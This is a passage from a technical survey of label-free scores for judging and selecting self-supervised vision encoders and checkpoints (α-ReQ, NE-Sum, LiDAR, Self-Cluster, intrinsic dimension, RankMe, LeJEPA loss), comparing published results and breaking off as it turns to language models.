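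The feature decay exponent and the weight exponent that WeightWatcher reports are both written α, but the weight exponent describes how the density of eigenvalues falls with their size. If one applied both definitions to the same power-law spectrum, a feature decay exponent of 1 would correspond to a density exponent of 2, and a faster decay would make the density exponent smaller.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the best α is neither too high nor too low, and support this with two theorems about linear readouts trained by gradient descent. According to the first, training time grows as N^α, where N is the number of training examples, because the readout learns very slowly along directions with little variance. With 10,000 examples, raising α from 1 to 2 multiplies N^α by 10,000. The second theorem gives an upper bound on the error for new data, and this bound is higher when α is small.

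The value 1 comes from outside the two theorems. An earlier result on linear regression with infinitely many features shows that a model can fit a noisy dataset perfectly without harm only if α is 1, and α is also about 1 in recordings of the visual cortex of mice and monkeys.

Agrawal and colleagues first tested nine ImageNet classifiers from three families (VGG, ResNet and vision transformers), fitting linear readouts for other image datasets to features from various layers. Features with α near 1 did best. But these came mostly from the deepest layers, which are likely to do well on object recognition whatever their spectrum, so the comparison is little help in judging whether α can be used to choose between finished models. The paper also reports the same correlation with accuracy, −0.922, for exponents above 1 and below 1. If accuracy peaks at 1, the correlation with α should be positive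 below it, so the figure may be a misprint or refer to the distance from 1.

A second set of experiments is closer to checkpoint selection. The team trained many Barlow Twins models on two small image datasets, varying the penalty on correlated features, the projector's width and the learning rate. α tracked accuracy across these settings, but the loss did not. Their proposed selection procedure uses α to reduce the number of labelled evaluations, but it still needs some. It fits labelled probes only to models whose α lies in a promising range, then uses the results to narrow the range.

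When Garrido and colleagues tested α-ReQ on their own models, accuracy did not clearly improve as α approached 1. On embeddings, lower values of α tended to be better, which agrees with RankMe. They also found that a power law describes collapsed embeddings poorly. In the nine searches, choosing by α-ReQ lost an average of 6.5 points on ImageNet. One loss of 36 points makes up more than half of the total and may be an error, because the same model was within two points of the label-guided choice on each of the other ten datasets. Without that search, the average loss is 2.8 points, still well above RankMe's.

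### NE-Sum and whitening

*Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), by Bobby He and Mete Ozay, treats the decay exponent as a scale. At one end are whitened features, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and at the other end are collapsed ones. He and Ozay find that the position on this scale affects performance on new data, particularly when there are few labels. Their score is called NE-Sum:

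NE-Sum = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / λ₁

The ratio equals d for fully whitened features. If each feature has mean zero, it is also the stable rank of the feature matrix, because each squared singular value is then N − 1 times the corresponding eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and this factor cancels.

Like stable rank, NE-Sum is very sensitive to a dominant direction. Centred features with singular values (13, 1, 1, 1) have an effective rank of about 2 but an NE-Sum of 1.02.

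All three scores so far depend only on the spectrum, and a simple linear map can give features almost any spectrum. A map that stretches the low-variance directions until all the variances are equal raises RankMe and NE-Sum to their maximum. If the map is invertible, a linear probe can undo it by adjusting its own weights, so the best accuracy a probe could reach is unchanged. Weight scores have a similar problem, since rescaling the weights can change the score without changing the function the model computes.

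In practice, the spectrum can still matter. He and Ozay devised a way to adjust, after training, how fast the spectrum of a network's features decays, and found that this improved transfer and made better use of scarce labels. The two results are compatible because a probe can use a direction with tiny variance when data and training time are unlimited, but may fail to when it has few labels or training steps. Spectral scores may therefore partly measure how easy the features are to use, in addition to what they contain.

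### Discounting variation between views

Some training losses make a high rank almost inevitable. Whitening losses, discussed in *Modulate Your Spectrum in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), come with a theoretical guarantee against dimensional collapse, so high-rank embeddings from a model trained with one are weak evidence of useful features. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) make this objection to RankMe in *LiDAR* and add that even a random function can produce features of high effective rank.

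LiDAR tries to count only the directions that help to tell one input from another. It treats each input as a class of its own and proceeds as follows:

1. Create several views of each input and compute their embeddings.
2. Average the embeddings of each input's views. The covariance of these averages, Σ_b, measures variation between inputs.
3. Measure how much the views of one input differ from their average, and average this over all inputs. This gives a second covariance, Σ_w, to which one adds a small constant on the diagonal.
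4. Form the matrix Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2) and apply the effective-rank formula to its eigenvalues.

The fourth step in effect divides the variation between inputs by the variation among views of the same input. In the noise example, suppose the useful directions have a variance of 1 between images and 0.1 among views, a ratio of 10. If new noise is drawn for every view, averaging over the views removes its variance between images, so its ratio is 0 and LiDAR correctly gives 2. But if the noise is part of each image and has the same two variances as the useful directions, its ratio is also 10 and LiDAR gives 4.

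The choice of views therefore determines what counts as noise. If the views change an image's colours, LiDAR discounts colour, even when the user wants to identify flowers. The user also has to know which alterations suit the model, so LiDAR is harder to use than scores that need only unaltered inputs.

Thilak and colleagues tested LiDAR on several self-supervised methods, including I-JEPA, which learns to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. When they varied I-JEPA's settings one at a time, Kendall's tau between score and probe accuracy was 0.82 for LiDAR and 0.58 for RankMe. Some of this gain came from using altered images, since RankMe reached 0.75 when computed on the same kind of images. Selecting a checkpoint by LiDAR or by this version of RankMe gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the best checkpoint.

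A workshop version of the paper reports three further comparisons. Each cell shows Kendall's tau, followed by the percentage points of ImageNet accuracy lost by choosing the top-scoring model.

| Models | RankMe | RankMe on views | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.50; 2.7 | 0.58; 1.3 | 0.82; 0.2 |
| VICReg | 0.21; 0.8 | 0.38; 0.8 | 0.81; 0.0 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83; 15.6 | 0.90; 15.6 | 0.84; 7.8 |

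LiDAR is clearly better for SimCLR and VICReg. In the last row, where Thilak and colleagues randomly drew 20 combinations of settings, RankMe on views had the highest correlation but picked a model 15.6 points below the best. LiDAR's pick was half as far below, which is still a large gap.

The results also depend on choices that are hard to make without labels. I-JEPA trains two copies of its encoder, a student and a teacher. The LiDAR figures above are for the student, but in the random search LiDAR computed on the teacher lost only 2.1 points. When the settings varied one at a time, however, the teacher gave the worse correlation, 0.68 against 0.82 for the student. For VICReg, the team used backbone features because LiDAR did much worse on embeddings, which a user could not have discovered without known accuracies.

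### Comparing inputs with one another

A different approach starts from how similar the features of different inputs are. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, introduced Self-Cluster, which compares the features with points spread evenly over a sphere. One scales every feature vector to length 1, so that the product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Let m be the average squared cosine over all pairs of different inputs. For evenly spread points in d dimensions, m is about 1/d. The score is

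Self-Cluster = (m − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

The score is about 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the vectors lie on one line. (The published formula uses the norm of the whole similarity matrix but leaves out a square. With the norm squared, it simplifies to the version above.) Contrastive training spreads features over the sphere, so a low value should be a good sign for models trained this way.

Self-Cluster is closely related to effective rank, even though it looks like a measure of clustering. The average squared cosine, m, depends only on the eigenvalues of the scaled feature matrix and is low when they are evenly spread. Noise can therefore improve this score too. If the feature vector has four dimensions and the features spread evenly over two of them, m is 1/2 and Self-Cluster is 0.33. Noise in the other two dimensions lowers m to 1/4 and Self-Cluster to 0.

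The original tests scored more than 1,000 image classifiers using their features for the ImageNet validation images. Only Self-Cluster, NE-Sum and stable rank correlated significantly with test accuracy. RankMe did not, but it was not designed for models trained with supervision, which made up most of the sample.

Tsitsulin and colleagues also tested the scores on graph embeddings, which represent each node of a network, such as a paper in a citation network, by a vector. They degraded nine graphs by removing links and measured how the scores correlated with a classifier's accuracy. RankMe's average correlation was 0.45 when they removed links at random, but −0.47 when they removed links while keeping every graph connected. NE-Sum's correlation changed from 0.49 to −0.71. Self-Cluster was more consistent, at 0.55 and 0.60, but these positive correlations mean that more clustered embeddings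 tended to be better, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests for contrastive image models. A user with a new kind of data therefore cannot assume that a higher score is better just because it was on another kind.

Diffusion spectral entropy, which Liao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also starts from pairs of inputs. It turns the distance between feature vectors xᵢ and xⱼ into a similarity that falls off like a bell curve:

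Gᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

One then rescales this matrix so that densely sampled regions do not dominate, and divides its eigenvalues by their sum. The score is the entropy of the resulting shares, which is high when the structure is varied rather than dominated by a few patterns. According to Arputharaj and colleagues, Liao's team found that the score predicted classification accuracy across a large set of models.

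The width σ determines what the score can detect. If σ is very small, each point is similar only to itself, and if σ is very large, all points are similar to each other. With feature vectors of length 1 and a σ of 10, the setting Arputharaj and colleagues used, no two similarities differ by more than about 2%. Over such a small range the exponential is almost linear, so G is approximately a constant plus a multiple of the cosines. The entropy then depends on the same matrix of cosines as Self-Cluster. In their comparison of 260 vision models, the two scores had a rank correlation of about −0.999, so there is little reason to compute both under these settings.

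### Counting local degrees of freedom

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the features near a typical point. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when crumpled into a ball. Ansuini and colleagues proposed intrinsic dimension as an indicator of quality in 2019. They estimated it using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

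In high dimensions, a small increase in radius takes in many more points. Let μ be the distance from a point to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If points are spread evenly in the neighbourhood, the probability that μ exceeds x is x^(−D), where D is the intrinsic dimension. The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

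Each ratio has the probability density Dμ^(−(D+1)), so the log-likelihood of N ratios is

N ln D − (D + 1) Σ ln μᵢ

Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives the estimate

D = N / Σ ln μᵢ

If each point's second-nearest neighbour is 1.1 times as far away as its nearest, D is 1 / ln 1.1, or about 10.5. If it is twice as far away, D is about 1.4.

According to Arputharaj and colleagues, Ansuini's team found that intrinsic dimension decreased towards the final layers of supervised convolutional networks. Networks with lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer had higher test accuracy. A natural interpretation is that a good classifier discards variation that doesn't matter for the task, such as an object's position or the lighting.

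The noise example gives a different result with this score. The table assumes a feature vector four wide, with values drawn from bell curves.

| Score | Two useful directions | With two noise directions added | Which values are supposed to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 2 | 4 | Higher |
| NE-Sum | 2 | 4 | Higher |
| Self-Cluster | 0.33 | 0 | Lower |
| LiDAR, noise drawn afresh for every view | 2 | 2 | Higher |
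| LiDAR, noise as stable across views as the useful directions | 2 | 4 | Higher |
| Intrinsic dimension | 2 | 4 | Lower |

Only intrinsic dimension gets worse. But it would rise in the same way if the two new directions were useful, because it is also computed without information about the task. It also cannot detect collapse, because features that have collapsed onto a line have an intrinsic dimension of 1, which would count as excellent.

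### Why high rank and low dimension can both be good

A high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension are compatible goals, because points on a curved shape can have both. Effective rank counts the straight directions that the whole cloud of points occupies, while intrinsic dimension counts the ways to move from one point to its neighbours.

Suppose the inputs differ in a single respect, the angle θ from which a camera sees an object. A network could represent the angle by eight features:

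cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ, cos 4θ, sin 4θ

If all angles are equally common, the eight features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is 8. But the intrinsic dimension is 1, because the points lie on a closed curve and their position on it depends only on θ.

With only cos θ and sin θ, a linear classifier can separate one continuous range of angles from the rest. With all eight features, it can pick out up to four separate ranges, such as the front, back and two sides of a car, because the curve bends through more directions and a flat boundary can cut it in more places. Good features might therefore have few local degrees of freedom, because the network has discarded irrelevant variation, and a high effective rank, because the remaining variation is arranged so that a linear probe can use it.

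### Choices that change the scores

Scores from two checkpoints are comparable only if the user computes them the same way, and even then some differences are unrelated to quality.

The number of inputs matters because effective rank can never exceed it. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images and found that 10,000 gave more than 95% of the final value for embeddings 2,048 wide. Tsitsulin and colleagues measured how many ImageNet images each score needed to come close to its value on the full training set:

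| Score | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Stable rank | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| NE-Sum | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| α-ReQ | 32,768 | Not reached with 65,536 |

A hospital with 500 scans could not estimate most of these scores accurately. It could still compare checkpoints on the same scans, but it would miss differences in the weaker directions. In tests by Arputharaj and colleagues, estimates of intrinsic dimension typically differed by about 8% between batches of inputs, and the method tends to underestimate dimensions above 20.

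Feature width is harder to deal with. A network with 2,048 features can reach a higher effective rank than one with 512, whether or not its features are better. Some researchers divide the score by the width, but this removes the effect of width only when the spectrum is nearly flat, and it can overcorrect otherwise. For example, if the eigenvalues of two networks both decay with an exponent of 1, NE-Sum is 6.8 for a width of 512 and 8.2 for a width of 2,048, so the raw score slightly favours the wider network. Dividing by the width gives 0.013 and 0.004, which strongly favours the narrower one.

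Subtracting the average of each feature can change a score as much as a real difference between models. Suppose centred features have variance 1 in each of four directions, so that effective rank and stable rank are both 4. If the average feature vector has length 3 and the user does not subtract it, its direction gets a weight of 10 instead of 1, which lowers stable rank to 1.3 and effective rank to about 3.4. ReLU features are never negative, so their averages are usually far from zero. The standard RankMe formula does not subtract the average, but α-ReQ and NE-Sum do because they use the covariance.

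For α-ReQ, the user must also decide which eigenvalues to include when fitting the line. Arputharaj and colleagues normally left out the first few and the last tenth, which gave a correlation of 0.32 between α and accuracy on a dataset of flower photographs. When they ended the fit halfway down the spectrum, the correlation was −0.29. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers found no theoretical reason to prefer one range.

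Finally, the score depends on the inputs. Garrido and colleagues found that effective rank was about half as large on other datasets as on ImageNet, probably because those datasets contain less of the variation that the features describe. The order of the models stayed nearly the same, which suggests that a developer can often use the pretraining images when data from the new task are unavailable. The relationship between the two scores was weaker for the car dataset, which has little in common with most of ImageNet, so inputs from the task are safer for specialised images like these.

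## When do feature-space scores pick the better vision model?

A feature-space score is useful for choosing a model only if it also works on models and tasks its inventors didn't test. Two 2026 studies tested this. Arputharaj and colleagues compared hundreds of finished models, much as a user of a public hub would. Kakati followed single training runs on artificial images, where the experimenter knows exactly what a good encoder should have learned. The scores worked moderately well in the first study and badly in the second.

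### A comparison of 260 finished models

Most of the 260 models belong to four architecture groups: 55 vision transformers, 64 ResNets, 63 RegNets and 52 ConvNeXts (the last two are newer convolutional designs). Developers trained 209 with labels, 32 by self-supervised learning and 19 with both.

Arputharaj and colleagues ran every model on six labelled datasets. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain everyday objects, Flowers-102 and Food-101 require finer distinctions, Places-365 contains scenes, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. ImageNet is the least reliable test because most of the models had already been trained on it.

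They measured quality with two probes. The linear probe finds its weights W in a single step:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X contains the feature vectors, each scaled to length 1. Each row of Y has a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Setting λ to 0.001 keeps the solution stable. The predicted class is the one with the largest output. The nearest-neighbour probe gives each test image the label of the training image with the most similar features, so it has no weights to fit.

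Many of the 260 models are closely related, such as versions of one ResNet trained with slightly different recipes, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. To account for this, the team grouped models with the same base architecture, feature width and training objective, then drew whole groups at random 1,000 times to estimate how uncertain each correlation was.

The table covers the linear probe. Each cell gives the number of datasets on which the score correlated significantly with accuracy in the expected direction, followed by the range of all the correlations. The architectures column has 24 cases, one for each combination of four architectures and six datasets.

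| Score (better values) | All models | Within architectures | Self-supervised models | Supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (lower) | 6 of 6; −0.76 to −0.18 | 16 of 24; −0.95 to 0.28 | 5 of 6; −0.88 to 0.28 | 3 of 6; −0.66 to −0.11 |
| RankMe (higher) | 5 of 6; 0.09 to 0.46 | 23 of 24; 0.18 to 0.94 | 2 of 6; −0.18 to 0.62 | 5 of 6; 0.18 to 0.52 |
| NE-Sum (higher) | 4 of 6; −0.26 to 0.41 | 15 of 24; −0.64 to 0.80 | 6 of 6; 0.37 to 0.89 | 2 of 6; −0.28 to 0.36 |
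| Self-Cluster (lower) | 3 of 6; −0.30 to 0.09 | 10 of 24; −0.76 to 0.54 | 5 of 6; −0.91 to −0.25 | 0 of 6; −0.15 to 0.09 |

### Intrinsic dimension across mixed models

Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent score when all the models were pooled. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.60 on CIFAR-100, −0.63 on ImageNet and −0.76 on Flowers-102, but only −0.37 on Food-101, −0.21 on EuroSAT and −0.18 on Places-365. If scores and accuracies roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.6 means the score orders about 71% of pairs of models correctly. A correlation of −0.2 means it orders about 57% correctly, which is not much better than chance.

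A low intrinsic dimension suggests that the network has discarded much of the variation in its inputs. Most of these networks learned to recognise objects, so they may have discarded information that is irrelevant to objects but useful for scenes and satellite images. That would explain why the score is weakest on those two datasets, though the study does not test it directly.

Part of the correlation comes from model size. With the number of parameters held fixed, the correlation weakened from −0.60 to −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and from −0.37 to −0.21 on Food-101, and it nearly disappeared on Places-365 (−0.02). It remained significant on the other five datasets.

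Intrinsic dimension also failed for ResNets on four of the six datasets, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.28. This is surprising because Ansuini's team first tested the score on convolutional networks, which include ResNets. It would have been little help in choosing among ResNets for a food or scene dataset, even though it is the best of these scores overall.

### Effective rank or feature width?

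RankMe has the opposite pattern. It is weak when all the models are pooled, but within a single architecture it has a significant positive correlation in 23 of 24 cases, with vision transformers on ImageNet the only exception. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that these scores should not be used to rank models of different architectures together.

The width of the feature vector may explain RankMe's success within architectures. Effective rank can never exceed this width, and the larger models in a family are usually both wider and more accurate. When the team divided RankMe by the width, only one of the 24 correlations was still significantly positive, and eight were significantly negative.

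Dividing by the width can overcorrect, so this does not prove that RankMe merely measures width. Measuring the correlation among models of equal width would be a fairer test. Without such a test, a user choosing between models in the same family should at least check whether the one RankMe scores highest is also the widest.

### Self-supervised and supervised models

The training objective matters most for Self-Cluster. Among self-supervised models, it correlated strongly with accuracy on every dataset except EuroSAT, where the correlation was −0.25 and not significant. Among supervised models, it did not correlate significantly with accuracy on any dataset. Unlike many self-supervised objectives, ordinary classification training does not push features towards an even spread. Many supervised vision transformers had a Self-Cluster value close to 1, the worst possible, regardless of their accuracy.

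NE-Sum also did much better on self-supervised models, with significant correlations on all six datasets. But only 32 of the models were self-supervised, and according to the paper's list, at least three of those had later been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues designed for self-supervised models, worked on only two of the six datasets for this group. They had advised comparing only runs of the same training method, but the 32 models come from many methods, with feature widths from 384 to 4,096 and training data ranging from ImageNet to about 2 billion web images. Still, a user of a public hub faces much the same mixture.

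The results also count against α-ReQ, which is based on the theory that a feature decay exponent of 1 is best. Accuracy should then rise as the exponent increases towards 1, but it fell on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365.

### The probe can create a correlation

Arputharaj and colleagues also tested the condition number, which is the largest singular value of the feature matrix divided by the smallest non-zero one. A large value means small changes in the data can greatly change the weights of a linear probe. The condition number had a significant positive correlation with linear-probe accuracy on four datasets, with the strongest, 0.55, on EuroSAT. Its correlation with nearest-neighbour accuracy was close to zero on four datasets and 0.33 on EuroSAT.

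The team attributes the first result to the least-squares solver, whose solution depends on the condition number. This explains why the probe matters but not why the correlation is positive, since a large condition number should make the solution worse. Feature width may again be involved, since wider features tend to have a larger condition number and give a linear probe more weights to fit.

The choice of probe had the opposite effect on Self-Cluster. Its pooled correlations became significant on all six datasets with the nearest-neighbour probe, ranging from −0.36 to −0.60. Both the score and this probe depend on the cosines between pairs of feature vectors, so they partly measure the same thing. Intrinsic dimension worked about equally well with either probe, which is another advantage.

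Results also depend on which models are in the pool. In an earlier test by Tsitsulin and colleagues, α-ReQ, NE-Sum and the condition number all correlated significantly with accuracy across about 30 supervised models, each among the best for its size or speed. Of the three, only NE-Sum still correlated significantly across more than 1,000 models. The larger test also used fewer images, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference.

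### LeJEPA's training loss as a score

Developers training their own model already have another label-free number, the training loss. For most joint-embedding methods it is a poor guide to quality. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, propose a method whose loss they consider informative enough for choosing a model. It has two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

The prediction loss is low when different views of an image have similar embeddings. SIGReg prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same bell curve in every direction. It projects the embeddings onto many random lines and measures how far the distribution of points on each line is from a standard bell curve. The setting λ balances the prediction loss and SIGReg.

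Balestriero and LeCun trained models with different learning rates, weight decay, training lengths and values of λ. Models with lower training loss tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude. Because the scale of the loss depends on λ, they also divided the loss by a power of λ. A power of about 0.4 raised the correlation to nearly 0.99, but finding that power required accuracies from labelled tests, which the plain loss does not need.

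This result is much stronger than those for most feature-space scores, and it covers several datasets and architectures. But it comes from comparing different training runs, and a developer may also want to choose which checkpoint of a single run to keep.

### Training runs with known answers

Kakati used a generator whose images depend on three known factors, because nobody can list everything an encoder should learn from natural photographs. The images imitate the output of a calorimeter, a layered detector that absorbs a particle and records where its energy goes. Two shape coordinates determine how the signal spreads over four layers, and the particle's energy mainly determines the signal's strength. For each layer, the generator draws 100 random points from the resulting pattern, which makes the image grainy.

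The encoders were small vision transformers with 0.7 million parameters, trained with a reduced version of LeJEPA. The two views of each image had the same three factors and differed only in the random points.

Kakati measures quality with a score called readability. At each saved checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder, computed features for 4,000 generated images, and fitted a ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) to predict the three factors from those features. Readability is the average R² of these predictions on 2,000 other images. An untrained encoder already reaches 0.56.

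Readability fell abruptly in nine of the ten runs with default settings, ending 0.14 to 0.28 below its peak, while the training loss and RankMe kept improving. Each declining encoder lost one combination of the three factors, while two other combinations stayed almost perfectly readable. Across all the experiments, 55 of the 56 declines involved practically the same combination.

Kakati checked whether the measurement itself could be responsible. The same drop appeared with two nonlinear probes and with a fresh set of test images. The rise in effective rank remained in 11 of 13 runs after Kakati subtracted the average feature vector, so it was not just a result of how RankMe treats that average.

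### Most signals improved during the decline

Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals: the loss, SIGReg, the standard deviation of the features, LiDAR and the seven scores that Arputharaj and colleagues compared. The comparison covered 25 declining runs and 10 runs with no decline. The declining runs scored better than the others on eight signals at every checkpoint after the decline began. They scored consistently worse only on α-ReQ, while the loss and the condition number gave mixed results. The exact count is less certain than the general pattern, because the two groups had a different mix of settings and the result for SIGReg depends on how one aligns the runs in time.

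A signal could still be useful as an alarm if it changed suddenly when the decline began. Kakati applied three standard methods for detecting sudden changes and counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset. The best combinations of signal and method each caught only 9 of 26 declines, even though Kakati picked them after seeing the results. They used intrinsic dimension, SIGReg and a version of α-ReQ. Intrinsic dimension gave false alarms in at least six of the 13 runs without a decline, compared with two for SIGReg. RankMe caught at most six declines and LiDAR three.

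The signals were no better for choosing a checkpoint afterwards. In all 28 declining runs used for this test, the lowest loss and the highest RankMe both occurred at or after the onset of the decline. Choosing by either signal left readability a median of 0.21 below its peak, the same as keeping the last checkpoint. That drop is about half of what the encoders had gained over an untrained one by their peak, when median readability was 0.97.

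α-ReQ did better because it favoured early checkpoints. It lost little in the declining runs and a median of 0.03 in the others. But its exponent was typically around 5 or 6 in these runs and moved further from 1 after the onset, so choosing the value closest to 1 mostly meant stopping early. In a run that keeps improving for a long time, the same rule could be expensive.

One alarm did work, and Kakati found it by mistake. LiDAR normally compares groups of views made in the same way as the training views, but Kakati's first version used groups of images with the same energy and different shapes. It detected 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm, so the features contained evidence of the decline. But building such groups requires knowing the factors in advance. This version's score also rose during the decline, so anyone using it to measure quality would still have chosen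 a bad checkpoint.

### Why the loss could fall while readability fell

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) helps to explain why the loss did not prevent the decline. The paper assumes that the images depend on independent Gaussian factors with a correlation of ρ between the two views, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. It proves that, under these assumptions, an encoder that minimises LeJEPA's loss recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection, so a linear probe can read them perfectly.

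The proof splits each feature into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts contribute shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of the feature's variance, the feature's correlation between the two views is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

When the correlation ρ between the views' factors is 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 across views, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Higher correlation means lower prediction loss, so linear features give the lowest loss. But if the views have identical factors, ρ is 1 and every kind of feature has a correlation of 1. The loss is then the same for all of them, so minimising it doesn't push the encoder to keep the factors in a form that a linear probe can read.

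Kakati's default runs had identical factors in both views. When Kakati made the shape coordinates only partly correlated between views, no run declined. This fits the theorem, but Kakati warns against treating the theorem as the explanation, because it describes the best possible encoder, whereas the decline happened during training. The energy also stayed readable even though it remained identical in both views.

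The decline also depended on other choices. It did not occur in any of ten runs of a masked autoencoder like MAE, or in runs with less grainy images. When λ was raised to the value Balestriero and LeCun recommend, three of ten runs declined instead of nine. The evidence comes from one image generator and small encoders, so it shows that a decline can go unnoticed but not how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

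### Comparing models and monitoring one run

Kakati's result does not refute the claim about LeJEPA's loss, because a loss can rank different runs correctly and still pick the wrong checkpoint within each of them. An example with invented numbers shows how:

| Run | Loss at epoch 100 | Accuracy at epoch 100 | Loss at epoch 300 | Accuracy at epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 62% | 0.40 | 60% |
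| B | 0.40 | 72% | 0.30 | 70% |
| C | 0.30 | 82% | 0.20 | 80% |

At either epoch, the loss ranks the three runs perfectly. But within every run, the checkpoint with the lower loss is worse. Runs differ in settings such as the learning rate, and bad settings can worsen both loss and accuracy. Within a run the settings are the same, and the loss falls mainly because training continues. The loss can improve along with accuracy, but it doesn't show if accuracy peaks and then drops.

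This distinction does not fully resolve the conflict between the results. Kakati also compared runs with each other, and most signals favoured the wrong group when declining runs were compared with the rest. Those runs had similar settings, whereas Balestriero and LeCun varied the settings widely. A score that separates good settings from bad ones may still fail among runs that all look reasonable.

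The two studies also measured different things. Readability weights three factors equally, while ImageNet accuracy depends only on whatever separates the classes. An encoder could therefore lose a factor that a particular classification task doesn't need, which would lower its readability but not its accuracy on that task.

Thilak and colleagues found that on natural images, effective rank peaked early within single runs of I-JEPA and then fell, while the best classification accuracy came at a very different point. LiDAR rose more steadily and tracked accuracy much better. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage does not extend to tasks such as segmentation, which assigns a class to every part of an image. The study followed 16 self-supervised methods through training. Segmentation got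 worse late in training in all of them, even though the loss converged and classification usually continued to improve.

Dai and colleagues computed Kendall's tau between each score and segmentation quality across the checkpoints of each run, then averaged the results over methods and four datasets. They computed the older scores twice, once from whole-image features and once from the features of small image patches, which segmentation uses.

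| Score | Whole-image features | Patch features |
|---|---|---|
| α-ReQ | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| RankMe | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| LiDAR | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues' score | Not applicable | 0.57 |

Their own score combines the effective rank with a measure of how well the features separate into classes. Because there are no labels, it sorts the patch features into clusters with k-means and treats each cluster as a class. It takes the distance from each patch to the nearest other cluster, subtracts the radius of the patch's own cluster, and adds a multiple of the effective rank.

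Choosing checkpoints by this score improved segmentation by an average of 3.0 points over the last checkpoint, compared with 3.6 for choosing with labels. Choosing by training loss made segmentation 1.0 point worse. Much of the score's gain came from MoCo v3, whose last checkpoint was very poor. Without MoCo v3, the average gain is about 2 points. The procedure returns up to three candidates, so the user may still have to choose among them.

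The problem also affects large models. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) describes the decline of patch-level features during long training as known but unsolved, and introduces a method called Gram anchoring to prevent it. A developer who needs patch-level features therefore has good reason to keep earlier checkpoints, regardless of the loss or effective rank.

### Do the scores measure spread or content?

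Kakati attributes the failure of effective rank to the fact that it measures how evenly features spread over directions, not what they encode. If so, spreading features more evenly should help when what they encode stays the same, but not necessarily when it can change.

The theory behind LeJEPA supports the first part. Balestriero and LeCun compare two sets of features that contain the same information and have the same total variance, but only one set varies equally in all directions. They prove that an ordinary linear probe's fitted weights are less certain with the uneven features. The total uncertainty is proportional to the sum of 1 divided by each direction's variance. With two directions, the sum is 2 if both variances are 1, but about 10.5 if they are 1.9 and 0.1, which makes the uncertainty more than five times as large. Because the proof assumes that both sets contain the same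 information, it cannot show which of two encoders has learned more useful information.

An experiment in *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) supports the second part. LeJEPA normally applies SIGReg only to the embeddings from the projector, which users discard. The experiment added a second SIGReg term directly to the encoder's features. The features became more Gaussian by several measures, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points with a linear probe and by 4.3 points with a nearest-neighbour probe. The features of different views also became less alike, so the extra term may have interfered with learning what the views have in common.

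The explanation is less convincing as a general rule. Dai and colleagues traced the decline of MoCo v3 to a dimensional collapse in its patch features, a loss of spread that effective rank can detect. In DINO, another of the 16 methods, the classes became harder to separate instead. That is closer to Kakati's case, where the encoder lost something useful without any visible collapse.

Adding a measure of separability does not fully solve the problem either. For DINO, the correlation between Dai and colleagues' score and segmentation quality was close to zero on two of the four datasets and not significant on a third. The clusters come from the features themselves, so they may not match the classes a user cares about.

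## Do geometric scores work for language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and, at each position, estimates the probability of every token that could come next. The last step of this calculation has the same form in nearly all models:

p = softmax(Wh)

Here h is the hidden state, the vector of d features that the last layer produces at the current position. W is the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, and it has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by h gives one number per token, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1.

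Researchers compute geometric scores either from W, which requires no text, or from hidden states, which requires running the model on text. Every layer has hidden states, but most researchers use those from the last layer. Some use only the hidden state of each text's last token, because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text, while others use every token's. Researchers can also compare the trained model with an untrained one of the same design.

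### Text loss as the baseline

Anyone who can run a language model on text can also measure its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of T tokens u₁, u₂, …, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁)

A user who wants to know how well a model answers exam questions can use its loss on ordinary text as a label-free score, because the text already contains the correct next tokens. For example, if the model gives every actual next token a probability of 1/8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08.

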